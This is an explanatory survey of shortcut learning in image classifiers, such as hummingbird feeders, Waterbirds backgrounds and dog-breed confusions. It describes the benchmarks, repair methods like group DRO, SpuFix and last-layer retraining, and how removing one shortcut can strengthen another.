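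A person still has to decide which of SpRAy's groups are suspicious. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) mentions more recent methods that automatically measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut, by comparing the classifier's maps with those of a second program trained to predict the shortcut. But someone has to know what the shortcut is before training the second program.

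### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful shortcuts. They call a shortcut harmful only if the feature alone triggers the label when the object is absent. People use context too, so slightly higher confidence in the label "hummingbird" when the bird is near a feeder is not an error.

An empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" meets this definition, as do graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves labelled "koala". Some of the feeder pictures showed bees, but the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feature can also belong to two classes. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training pictures, so the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat".

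The search starts from the 2,048 weighted features that add up to a class's score. Neuhaus and colleagues took these values for all the training pictures of a class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which the pictures differ most. The score can then be written as

score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

where each α is the contribution of one component. For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to the feeder.

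To find out what a component represented, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered its pixels to make that α as large as possible. If the result showed a feeder with no bird, and the classifier labelled it a hummingbird with high confidence, the component was probably harmful. The method requires a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because an ordinary one would produce only meaningless noise.

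In each class, they did this for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures got the highest confidence. A person then judged each component from the generated picture, five training pictures and their explanation maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes.

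The researchers confirmed their findings on real photographs. From a collection of nine million, they picked 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, all showing the feature without the object, and called the result Spurious ImageNet. They included a picture only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong, so the set can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary picture of a feeder misleads a classifier. In a small check without this filter, their adversarially trained classifier labelled six of ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of ten canal scenes "gondola" and seven of ten American flags "flagpole".

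### Taking the feeder out of the score

The remedy, SpuFix, subtracts a harmful component's contribution whenever it is positive:

new score = score − Σ max(α, 0)

The sum covers only the components that the two people marked as harmful. Suppose a bee sits on a feeder, and the "hummingbird" score consists of a constant of 2, −1 for the missing bird and +6 for the feeder. The total of 7 is higher than the score of 5 for "bee", so the image is mislabelled. SpuFix removes the 6, which lowers the "hummingbird" score to 1 and changes the label to "bee". If a real hummingbird is at the feeder and contributes +7 instead of −1, removing the 6 lowers the score from 15 to 9, and the label stays correct.

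SpuFix needs no new labels or retraining. To use it on another network, the researchers looked for the direction in that network's features that best matched each harmful component. To test the effect, they measured how well a class's score separates real examples of the class from Spurious ImageNet pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Classifier | Test accuracy, before and after | Separation, before and after |
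|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet only | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained first on a larger ImageNet | 87.0%, 87.0% | 0.910, 0.913 |

The gain is large for the classifier in which the researchers found the features but small for most others. In the unfiltered check, which used the same classifier, wrong labels fell from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canals and from seven to none for flags.

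Training on the larger ImageNet helped ConvNeXt-L far more than SpuFix did. That dataset has about 21,000 classes, including "bird feeder", "flag" and "eucalyptus", so training pushes a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. This suggests that giving a shortcut its own label is a fairly simple defence, though it works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

The ConvNeXt-L with the larger training set had a high separation score on "quill", 0.93, because it scored pictures of real quills higher than pictures of handwriting without a quill. But it still labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures as "quill".

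### Why the test scores looked fine

The tag on the horse pictures was also in PASCAL VOC's test pictures, so a classifier that relied on it scored higher. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, although researchers used the collection constantly.

ImageNet's test pictures hardly ever include an empty hummingbird feeder, because the hummingbird pictures show hummingbirds and the standard list of classes has none for feeders. The classifier can therefore label feeders "hummingbird" without lowering its score.

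The "puck" class is even worse. The puck is often tiny or outside the cropped picture, and one strong classifier labelled every Spurious ImageNet picture for this class "puck" because of the players and the rink. Relying on these cues produces correct answers on the ordinary test. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore see the small loss of accuracy after SpuFix as partly a good sign, since some of the lost answers had been right only because of a shortcut.

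### How common such features are

The 233 classes are almost a quarter of ImageNet. An earlier study, *Salient ImageNet* by Singla and Feizi, reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it counted any feature the classifier responded to outside the object, harmful or not. It also found no spurious features in 46 of the 100 classes that later went into Spurious ImageNet. Each search evidently missed some of what the other found, so the true number is probably higher than either count.

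Neither count measures how often classifiers make mistakes because of these features. That depends on how often the features appear without the object, which varies between uses.

### What newer audits have found

Training without class labels does not remove the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Two pictures of garbage trucks scored as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner, much like the horse tag. A classifier built on CLIP's features distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture.

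A more worrying case involves chest X-rays. A COVID-19 classifier built on a medical version of CLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the X-rays came from two collections, and in the more varied one, the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it. The underlying model had treated X-rays as similar because they had similar text on them.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tried to automate the search in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looking inside an ImageNet classifier for concepts that strongly influence a label but seldom appear in pictures of the object. Their method again picked out bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". This agreement between two quite different methods is reassuring, but they report shortcuts for only these two classes, and a person still has to work out what each concept means.

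Recent audits also cover vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text and can answer questions about a picture. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to suggest objects that often accompany a target, and a detector to find pictures with and without them. For one model, the strongest false cue for "bird" was again a feeder. Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, was tested on pictures that did not contain the target. It wrongly reported the target in 18.8% of pictures with the strongest cue and 1.9% of those without, averaged over the 100 Spurious ImageNet classes. These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers picked the most misleading cue for each class.

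In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a collection of billions of web pictures for scenes in which a model reports an object that isn't there. For 380 kinds of object and three models, they found more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures that triggered this error, about 950,000 pictures in all. Some of the links are easy to guess, such as mountainsides and "ptarmigan", a mountain bird. Others are not, such as the leopard one model reported in pictures of beads. The search relied on a detector to confirm that the object was absent, but when people checked a sample for one of the models, 5.2% of the pictures contained the object and another 7.8% were unclear.

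## Animals on unfamiliar backgrounds, and attempts at repair

A classifier can report a hummingbird at an empty feeder, and it can also miss an animal in plain view because the animal's usual surroundings are absent. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona illustrate the second error with three photographs of cows, which they ran through Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

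Three photographs can't show how common the problem is, so the researchers looked for a way to measure it.

### Camera traps in familiar and new places

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which are fixed outdoor cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or motion. Camera traps suit a study of backgrounds because the scene behind the animals hardly changes and no photographer decides what goes into the frame.

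Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as coyotes and bobcats. They trained classifiers on even-day pictures from ten places, then tested them on odd-day pictures from the same places and on pictures from nine others. They used the remaining place to decide when to stop training. Both tests contained much the same species, but only the odd-day pictures had familiar backgrounds.

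| | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classification error, animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Average precision for finding the animal | 77.1 | 70.2 |

On whole pictures, the error more than doubled at new places. The background probably doesn't explain all of this increase, because the error also more than doubled when cropping removed most of the background (second row). Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ from place to place. The researchers show failures such as a bobcat labelled "cat" and a bobcat in an unusual pose labelled "raccoon", which look more like confusion between similar animals and trouble with an unusual view. The study measures the total increase in error at new places, and shortcuts account for an unknown part of it.

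Extra pictures from the same places helped little. Training on all the available pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new places from 80.6% to only 83.4%. The researchers estimated that a classifier needs 10,000 examples of an animal to do as well at new places as it does at familiar ones with 500. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points. The researchers expected the gap between new and familiar places to narrow with many more than ten training places.

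At new places, accuracy fell much less for finding animals than for naming them. Camera traps often take several pictures in a row, and when the researchers kept only the detector's most confident answer from each series, average precision was 84.8 at familiar places and 84.1 at new ones. This is mildly encouraging for self-driving cars, but when the detectors were set to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of their detections were correct.

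A year later, Beery, Morris and Yang used this difference to build a practical workaround, described in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019). They combined a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled pictures from each new region. Research on the problem continues, and *WildIng* (2026) tests a newer model on the same American pictures and on others from the African savanna.

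### Waterbirds: one background for each class

A new camera location changes many things at once, but in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues changed only the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (oceans and lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). The classifier has to distinguish water birds, such as gulls and mallards, from land birds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. The dataset, called Waterbirds, became the most widely used test of whether a classifier relies on backgrounds.

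Class and background together divide the 4,795 training pictures into four groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list their sizes, though they attach them to the wrong groups. By the 95% rule, the sizes must be:

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
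| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A program that looked only at the background would classify 4,555 of these pictures correctly, or 95%, but it would misclassify every land bird on water and every water bird on land. A program that misclassified every water bird on land and nothing else would score 98.8%.

Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst, exposes such failures however small that group is. Measuring it requires enough test pictures of the rare combinations, so Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the test set has 5,794 pictures, and a separate validation set for choosing settings has 1,199. When researchers report average accuracy on Waterbirds, they usually weight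 the four groups by their shares in the training set, the same proportions an ordinary held-out test set would have.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. If that group was water birds on land, getting 40% of them wrong lowered the average by only half a point. The network had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 in the smallest group, so it had evidently memorised those 56 without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

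### Dog breeds on swapped backgrounds

The closest thing to a controlled version of the husky experiment uses four breeds of dog. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, had an image generator draw bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six settings, 152,064 pictures in all. A second program wrote captions for the pictures, and the researchers discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". They then paired breeds with backgrounds in training and changed the pairs in the test. In one of the hard versions, the pairs were:

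| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle | mountains |
| Dachshund | mountains | snow |
| Labrador | snow | desert |
| Corgi | desert | jungle |

The training pictures came in two batches. In one, 97% of the pictures of each breed had that breed's usual background, and in the other 87% did. The rest showed dogs on beaches. Every breed had the same number of pictures, so favouring one breed would not improve a classifier's accuracy.

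On held-out pictures with the same pairs of breed and background as in training, accuracy was 98% to 99%. On pictures with changed pairs, a ResNet-50 with standard training got 71.3% right. Random guessing would get 25%, and a classifier that used only the background would get 0%, because each test background had appeared with a different breed in training. The network had therefore learned a good deal about the dogs themselves, but the background still misled it on many pictures.

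The kinds of mistakes the classifier made support this reading. In its confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class received each label, the most frequent error was labelling dachshunds as Labradors. All the dachshunds in the test stood on snow, which was the usual background for Labradors in training. The researchers also show a bulldog in the mountains labelled "dachshund", the breed associated with that background in training. The two breeds in each pair don't look much alike, so resemblance is a weaker explanation here than for a husky and a wolf. Lynch and colleagues don't report a matrix from a classifier trained on evenly mixed backgrounds, which would have shown whether the backgrounds caused these errors.

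In an even harder task, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two different backgrounds, and the test swaps the pairs of backgrounds. No training picture breaks the pattern. The same kind of network scored 58.7% on the hard version of this task. The exact figures may not carry over to photographs, because the pictures are generated and a caption that mentions a dog does not guarantee that the picture shows a convincing dachshund.

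### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimises the average loss over all the training pictures. Since 95% of the pictures in Waterbirds fit the background rule, the average gives a network little reason to improve on the rest. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1 / n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, g is a group, n_g is the number of training pictures in that group, and the sum adds up the loss ℓ for each of those pictures x and its label y. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

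Suppose the average loss is 0.05 for land birds on land, 0.30 for land birds on water, 0.08 for water birds on water and 1.20 for water birds on land. The average weighted by group size is 0.08. Halving the loss on water birds on land would lower that average by only 0.007. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, which is 1.20 here, and the same improvement would halve it.

Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable. The researchers therefore gave each group a weight, which they updated after each step:

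new weight of g ∝ old weight of g · exp(η · loss of g)

The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and the weights always add up to 1. Groups with a high loss gain weight, so their pictures cause larger corrections to the network.

The new objective was not enough on its own. A large network can fit every training picture, which brings the loss close to zero in all the groups and leaves little to improve in the worst one. Trained this way, the network reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, and on a set of celebrity photographs it did no better than with standard training. The researchers then prevented the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, while standard training fell to 6.7%. Standard training minimises only the average loss,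 so a network that can't memorise the exceptions gets most of them wrong.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so the researchers added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. In their final comparison, with settings tuned for every method, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with standard training to 91.4% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the network equal numbers of pictures from each group raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%, so most of the gain doesn't require group DRO.

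Group DRO requires a background label for every training picture, as well as the usual class label. The background labels can be imperfect, but someone must already suspect roughly what the shortcut is. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, the researchers withheld gender and supplied "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender and 37.8% with standard training.

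Group DRO also needs training examples of the rare combinations of animal and background. Spawrious's training images include none of the combinations in its test, and Lynch and colleagues found smaller gains on it. Group DRO raised accuracy from 71.3% to 77.0% in the hard version with one background per breed, and from 58.7% to 60.9% in the hard version with shared backgrounds.

### Retraining only the last layer

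Kirichenko and colleagues found a repair that takes much less computation. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, then replaced only its last layer, which weights the features. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The balanced pictures came from the validation set. The researchers kept all the pictures in its smallest group and drew the same number from each of the others. They repeated this ten times with different draws and averaged the weights. They also used a Lasso-style penalty to drop unhelpful features, because the balanced set was small compared with the number of features. The method needs background labels only for this set, not for the training pictures. Most other methods also use a set with background labels,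 but only to choose their settings.

It works because the network had already learned to recognise the birds. To show this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on the same kind of pictures with plain grey behind the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

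| Training pictures | Birds with backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks did about equally well without the background. Even the network whose training pictures contained no exceptions recognised 94% of the birds in its worse class. It had learned the features it needed, but its last layer gave the background features too much weight.

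The researchers also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a water bird adds 2 points in favour of "water bird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1, and the network classifies the picture as a land bird. On a grey background, only the bird's 2 points count, so the network classifies it correctly. If a new last layer cuts the forest's contribution to a fifth, the total becomes 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the classification is correct even with the forest in the picture.

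The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds against grey, so it had no background to use as a shortcut, yet its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary pictures was just 75.2%. Some errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from cluttered scenes that the network has not learned to ignore, rather than from a learned link between forests and land birds.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO teaches a network better features or only better last-layer weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, the figures were 91.1% and 90%, so group DRO's advantage had come almost entirely from the last-layer weights. The choice of network mattered more. A pretrained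 ConvNeXt, which is a stronger network, reached 97% with standard training and a retrained last layer.

Most of these networks had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds, before they were trained on Waterbirds. A network without that earlier training may lack the features it needs, and retraining only its last layer can't add them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a small network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in tiny pictures with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of the training pictures. The network scored 99.2% on the ordinary test and 0.0% in its worst group. Retraining only the last layer, on pictures in which the shortcuts no longer matched the label, raised the worst group's score to 19.0%. Retraining the whole network on such pictures raised it to 71.3%.

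### Changing the training pictures

One way to break the link between background and label is to replace the backgrounds in existing photographs. Alavi did this on Waterbirds, where exact replacement is easy because the pictures were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Training minimises the usual loss on the edited pictures plus a penalty whenever the network's prediction changes with the background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.1% to 94.0%.

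This requires no background labels for individual pictures, but it does require knowing which feature to change and being able to change it without altering the animal. For ordinary photographs, this takes editing software. Alavi also tested a fully automatic version, in which one program compares the classifier's mistakes with its confident correct answers and suggests possible shortcuts. An image generator then edits the pictures, and a third program checks the results. On Waterbirds, the automatic version reached only 80.0%. The suggestions were mostly good, and the edits rarely damaged the object, but on the three datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background.

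Mistakes in the other direction do more harm. In a version of Waterbirds with watermarks as a second shortcut, replacing only the backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When Alavi also replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures, but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%, below the 66.5% from standard training. These wrong labels penalise the network for relying on the bird, while the watermark still predicts the label.

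Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, used a stranger kind of altered picture. Starting from a trained classifier, they looked for the smallest change to a picture x that would produce a different, randomly chosen label t. The altered picture x′ minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + γ · L(x′, t) − τ · q(x′, t) + β · (number of changed values)

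The first and last terms keep the change small. L is the classifier's loss for the new label, and q estimates how typical x′ is of real pictures with that label. The constants γ, τ and β set the balance between these aims. The results look almost identical to the originals. A picture of a water bird still shows a water bird, but the classifier now labels it "land bird".

The researchers then trained a new network on the altered pictures with these wrong labels and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right ones. The method needs no background labels, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for standard training. Because the new labels are random, the original bird and background don't predict them, so the network can learn only from the small changes. It is less clear why those changes should carry more information about birds than about backgrounds, since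 they come from a classifier that relied on both. The researchers point to the requirement that altered pictures look typical of the new class. Similar changes made without that requirement gave worst-group accuracies between 56.6% and 63.0%. On a second dataset, with big dogs mostly outdoors and small dogs mostly indoors, they do not report an improvement over standard training.

### Comparing the repairs

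Worst-group accuracy with standard training ranges from 60% to 75% in these studies, although all of them trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Training time and settings evidently matter a great deal, so comparing one study's "after" with another's can mislead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* complains that researchers rarely compare related methods at all. Alavi ran several of them under the same conditions and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the two hard versions of Spawrious:

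| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, one background per breed | Spawrious, shared backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| New last layer | 92.2% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Exact background replacement | 94.0% | not possible | not possible |
| Automatic edits | 80.0% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

No method does best on every dataset. Group DRO does worse on Waterbirds in Alavi's tests than in the original study, probably because Alavi always used the network's final state instead of stopping training early, which had helped Group DRO before. On Spawrious with shared backgrounds, every method misclassifies more than half the pictures in the worst group.

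High scores on Waterbirds also depend on the test data resembling the training data in other ways. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group without changing the backgrounds. Most of the repaired classifiers then lost worst-group accuracy, one of them by about 35%. Researchers have also adapted the repairs to models trained on web-scale data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) did this for CLIP by describing the unwanted background in words.

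### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs can have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" vehicles, such as trucks and vans, and has nothing to do with driving. Each picture shows a vehicle pasted onto a city or country scene, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the vehicle in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both matched in 90.25% and neither in 0.25%.

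Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the average when the background, the object or both did not match. They trained group DRO with labels for one shortcut or for both:

| Training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
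| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When trained with labels for the background only, the network relied less on the background, but a misleading object lowered its accuracy by more than twice as much as before. Labels for the object had the reverse effect, reducing reliance on the object but making the network more vulnerable to a misleading background. Training a new last layer with background labels had an effect similar to that of the first method but milder, and the accuracy lost to a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 13.6 points.

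Methods that guess the groups without labels have the same trouble. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and treats the pictures it gets wrong as the rare group. On UrbanCars, the length of this first training determined which shortcut the method repaired. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers mostly followed the background, so its mistakes were pictures with an unusual background. Giving those pictures more weight reduced the loss from a misleading background to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a misleading object to 13.3. After two passes, the network relied more on the object, and the method reduced the loss from a misleading object to 5.3 points but raised the loss from a misleading background to 23.3.

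Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model in which each cue votes with a fixed strength. If a cue matches the label in a share ρ of the training pictures, its strength is log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). In the invented example of wolves and huskies, body shape was right in 85% of pictures and snow in 95%, which gives strengths of 1.73 and 2.94. Suppose a watermark also matches the label in 90%, for a strength of 2.20. The classifier is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh those against it:

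| Picture of a wolf | Before removing the snow cue | After |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, misleading watermark | 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20 ≈ 2.5, right | 1.73 − 2.20 ≈ −0.5, wrong |
| No snow, misleading watermark | 1.73 − 2.94 − 2.20 ≈ −3.4, wrong | 1.73 − 2.20 ≈ −0.5, wrong |

Removing the snow shortcut makes the classifier mislabel a wolf on snow with a misleading watermark, because the snow had been compensating for the watermark. In general, removing a shortcut turns a right answer into a wrong one when the total was positive but no larger than that shortcut's strength. The worst case still improves, here from −3.4 to −0.5. In the UrbanCars results, too, the loss when neither cue matched shrank even as one of the other losses grew.

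Results on the version of Waterbirds with watermarks matched the model's prediction. Replacing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Changing both cues raised it to 98.2%. Repairing one shortcut can therefore worsen the errors caused by another and still be worthwhile. Worst-group accuracy alone would not show which pictures the classifier had become worse at recognizing.

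The effect can also occur with shortcuts that nobody planted. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and when Li and colleagues added a similar one to all the validation pictures, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Models trained on far larger web collections also lost accuracy, though less. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered backgrounds made it slightly less dependent on backgrounds, but the watermark's boost to the "carton" class rose from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this increase amounts to three pictures and is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

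Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each known shortcut, on pictures with that shortcut altered. Another small classifier estimates which kind of altered picture a new one most resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone must list the shortcuts in advance and provide a way to alter each one.

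A repair based on an incomplete list of shortcuts can fail. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures and removed four. On pictures where only the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42 points. No training method can reliably complete such a list from the pictures and labels alone, because the same data can fit two different accounts of which feature belongs to the animal and which is incidental.

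## Dog breeds in ImageNet: classes that really look alike

A classifier that used no shortcuts would still make mistakes, because the animals in some classes look too alike to tell apart with certainty. More than 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, including the Siberian husky, the malamute and the "Eskimo dog". The timber wolf and the red wolf also have their own classes.

### Why breeds are hard to tell apart

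Some breeds look very similar. Vasudevan and colleagues show a kuvasz that their classifier labelled "Great Pyrenees", and both breeds are large and white. Dogs of the same breed can also differ a good deal. Puppies look unlike adults, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives the example of a brown Kelpie, which a person who has seen only black ones may not recognise as the same breed.

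The labels are also doubtful, since ImageNet relied on crowd workers with little training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) describes a test in which such workers answered yes-or-no questions about dogs that a classifier had mislabelled. They got 28.5% wrong with a standard form and 23.8% wrong with an improved one, while guessing would get about 50% wrong.

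Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation pictures that have exact copies in the training set with a different label. A network that had memorised its training pictures perfectly would get all 797 wrong. Most of these pictures either require a hard distinction, such as between two similar breeds, or show scenes for which several labels are valid.

ImageNet also mislabels wild animals. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) estimates that 12.3% of its wildlife pictures have wrong labels, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In five classes, more than 90% of the pictures are mislabeled. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets are often labeled as one another in both the training and validation sets. Vasudevan and colleagues gave up on separating these four and treated them as one class.

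### Huskies, malamutes and wolves

Standard networks do confuse ImageNet's sled dogs. The best figures come from *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), which was about privacy. The researchers trained 15 kinds of network on the original pictures and again on copies with blurred human faces. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the label with the highest score, and top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere among the five highest. The table gives averages over all the networks:

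| Class | Faces in the pictures | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo dog | original | 50.8% | 95.5% |
| Siberian husky | original | 46.3% | 97.0% |
| Eskimo dog | blurred | 38.0% | 95.1% |
| Siberian husky | blurred | 63.2% | 97.2% |

With the original pictures, both dog classes were well below the average top-1 accuracy of 70.0% over all 1,000 classes. Blurring human faces shifted the networks' predictions from "Eskimo dog" towards "Siberian husky", even though most of the pictures in these two classes contain no human face. The researchers conclude that the choice between the two labels is close to arbitrary, and the nearly constant top-5 accuracy supports this.

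Some of these errors are not real mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues regard every Siberian husky and malamute as also being an Eskimo dog, so they accept the label "Eskimo dog" for a husky, but not necessarily "Siberian husky" for an Eskimo dog.

The face study doesn't report which wrong labels the networks chose, so it gives no rate for huskies labelled as wolves. Vasudevan and colleagues' review implies a rough upper limit for one very accurate classifier. The two pairs of classes it confused most often, a pair of lizards and a pair of lemurs, were confused five times each. It therefore confused any given pair of husky and wolf classes at most four times among roughly 40 pictures of the two classes, and the true number could well be zero.

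When two breeds look alike, shortcuts unrelated to the dog itself can also influence how a network classifies it. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined how a ResNet-50 separates huskies from malamutes. On sixty pictures, the network gave "Siberian husky" an average probability of 0.377 and "Alaskan malamute" 0.203. After the researchers pasted a person into the lower right corner of each picture, both averages were 0.265. In a comparison case, they stayed near their original values, at 0.342 and 0.189. Perhaps malamutes appear with their owners more often in the training pictures.

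### People against networks

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* compares GoogLeNet, the winning classifier of 2014, with two people. Both practised first, because untrained people tend to overlook classes they don't know exist. They saw each test picture beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class, and chose five labels. They spent about a minute on the average picture, but several minutes on some breeds of dog.

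| | Practice pictures | Test pictures | Person's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The first annotator beat the network by a statistically significant margin. The second did much worse than the network, and almost half of that person's errors came from not considering the right class. The "human performance" on ImageNet cited in later papers is therefore the score of one well-practised person.

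The researchers then sorted the errors on the 1,500 pictures, roughly 100 by GoogLeNet and 75 by the first annotator. The main causes were:

| Cause of error | GoogLeNet | First annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog | 7 | 28 |
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or similar | 6 | 0 |
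| Overlooked class | not applicable | 18 |

So people have more trouble telling dog breeds apart than networks do. The person could easily recognize a plush toy or a tiny ant on a stem, but could not learn 120 breeds from 13 examples each.

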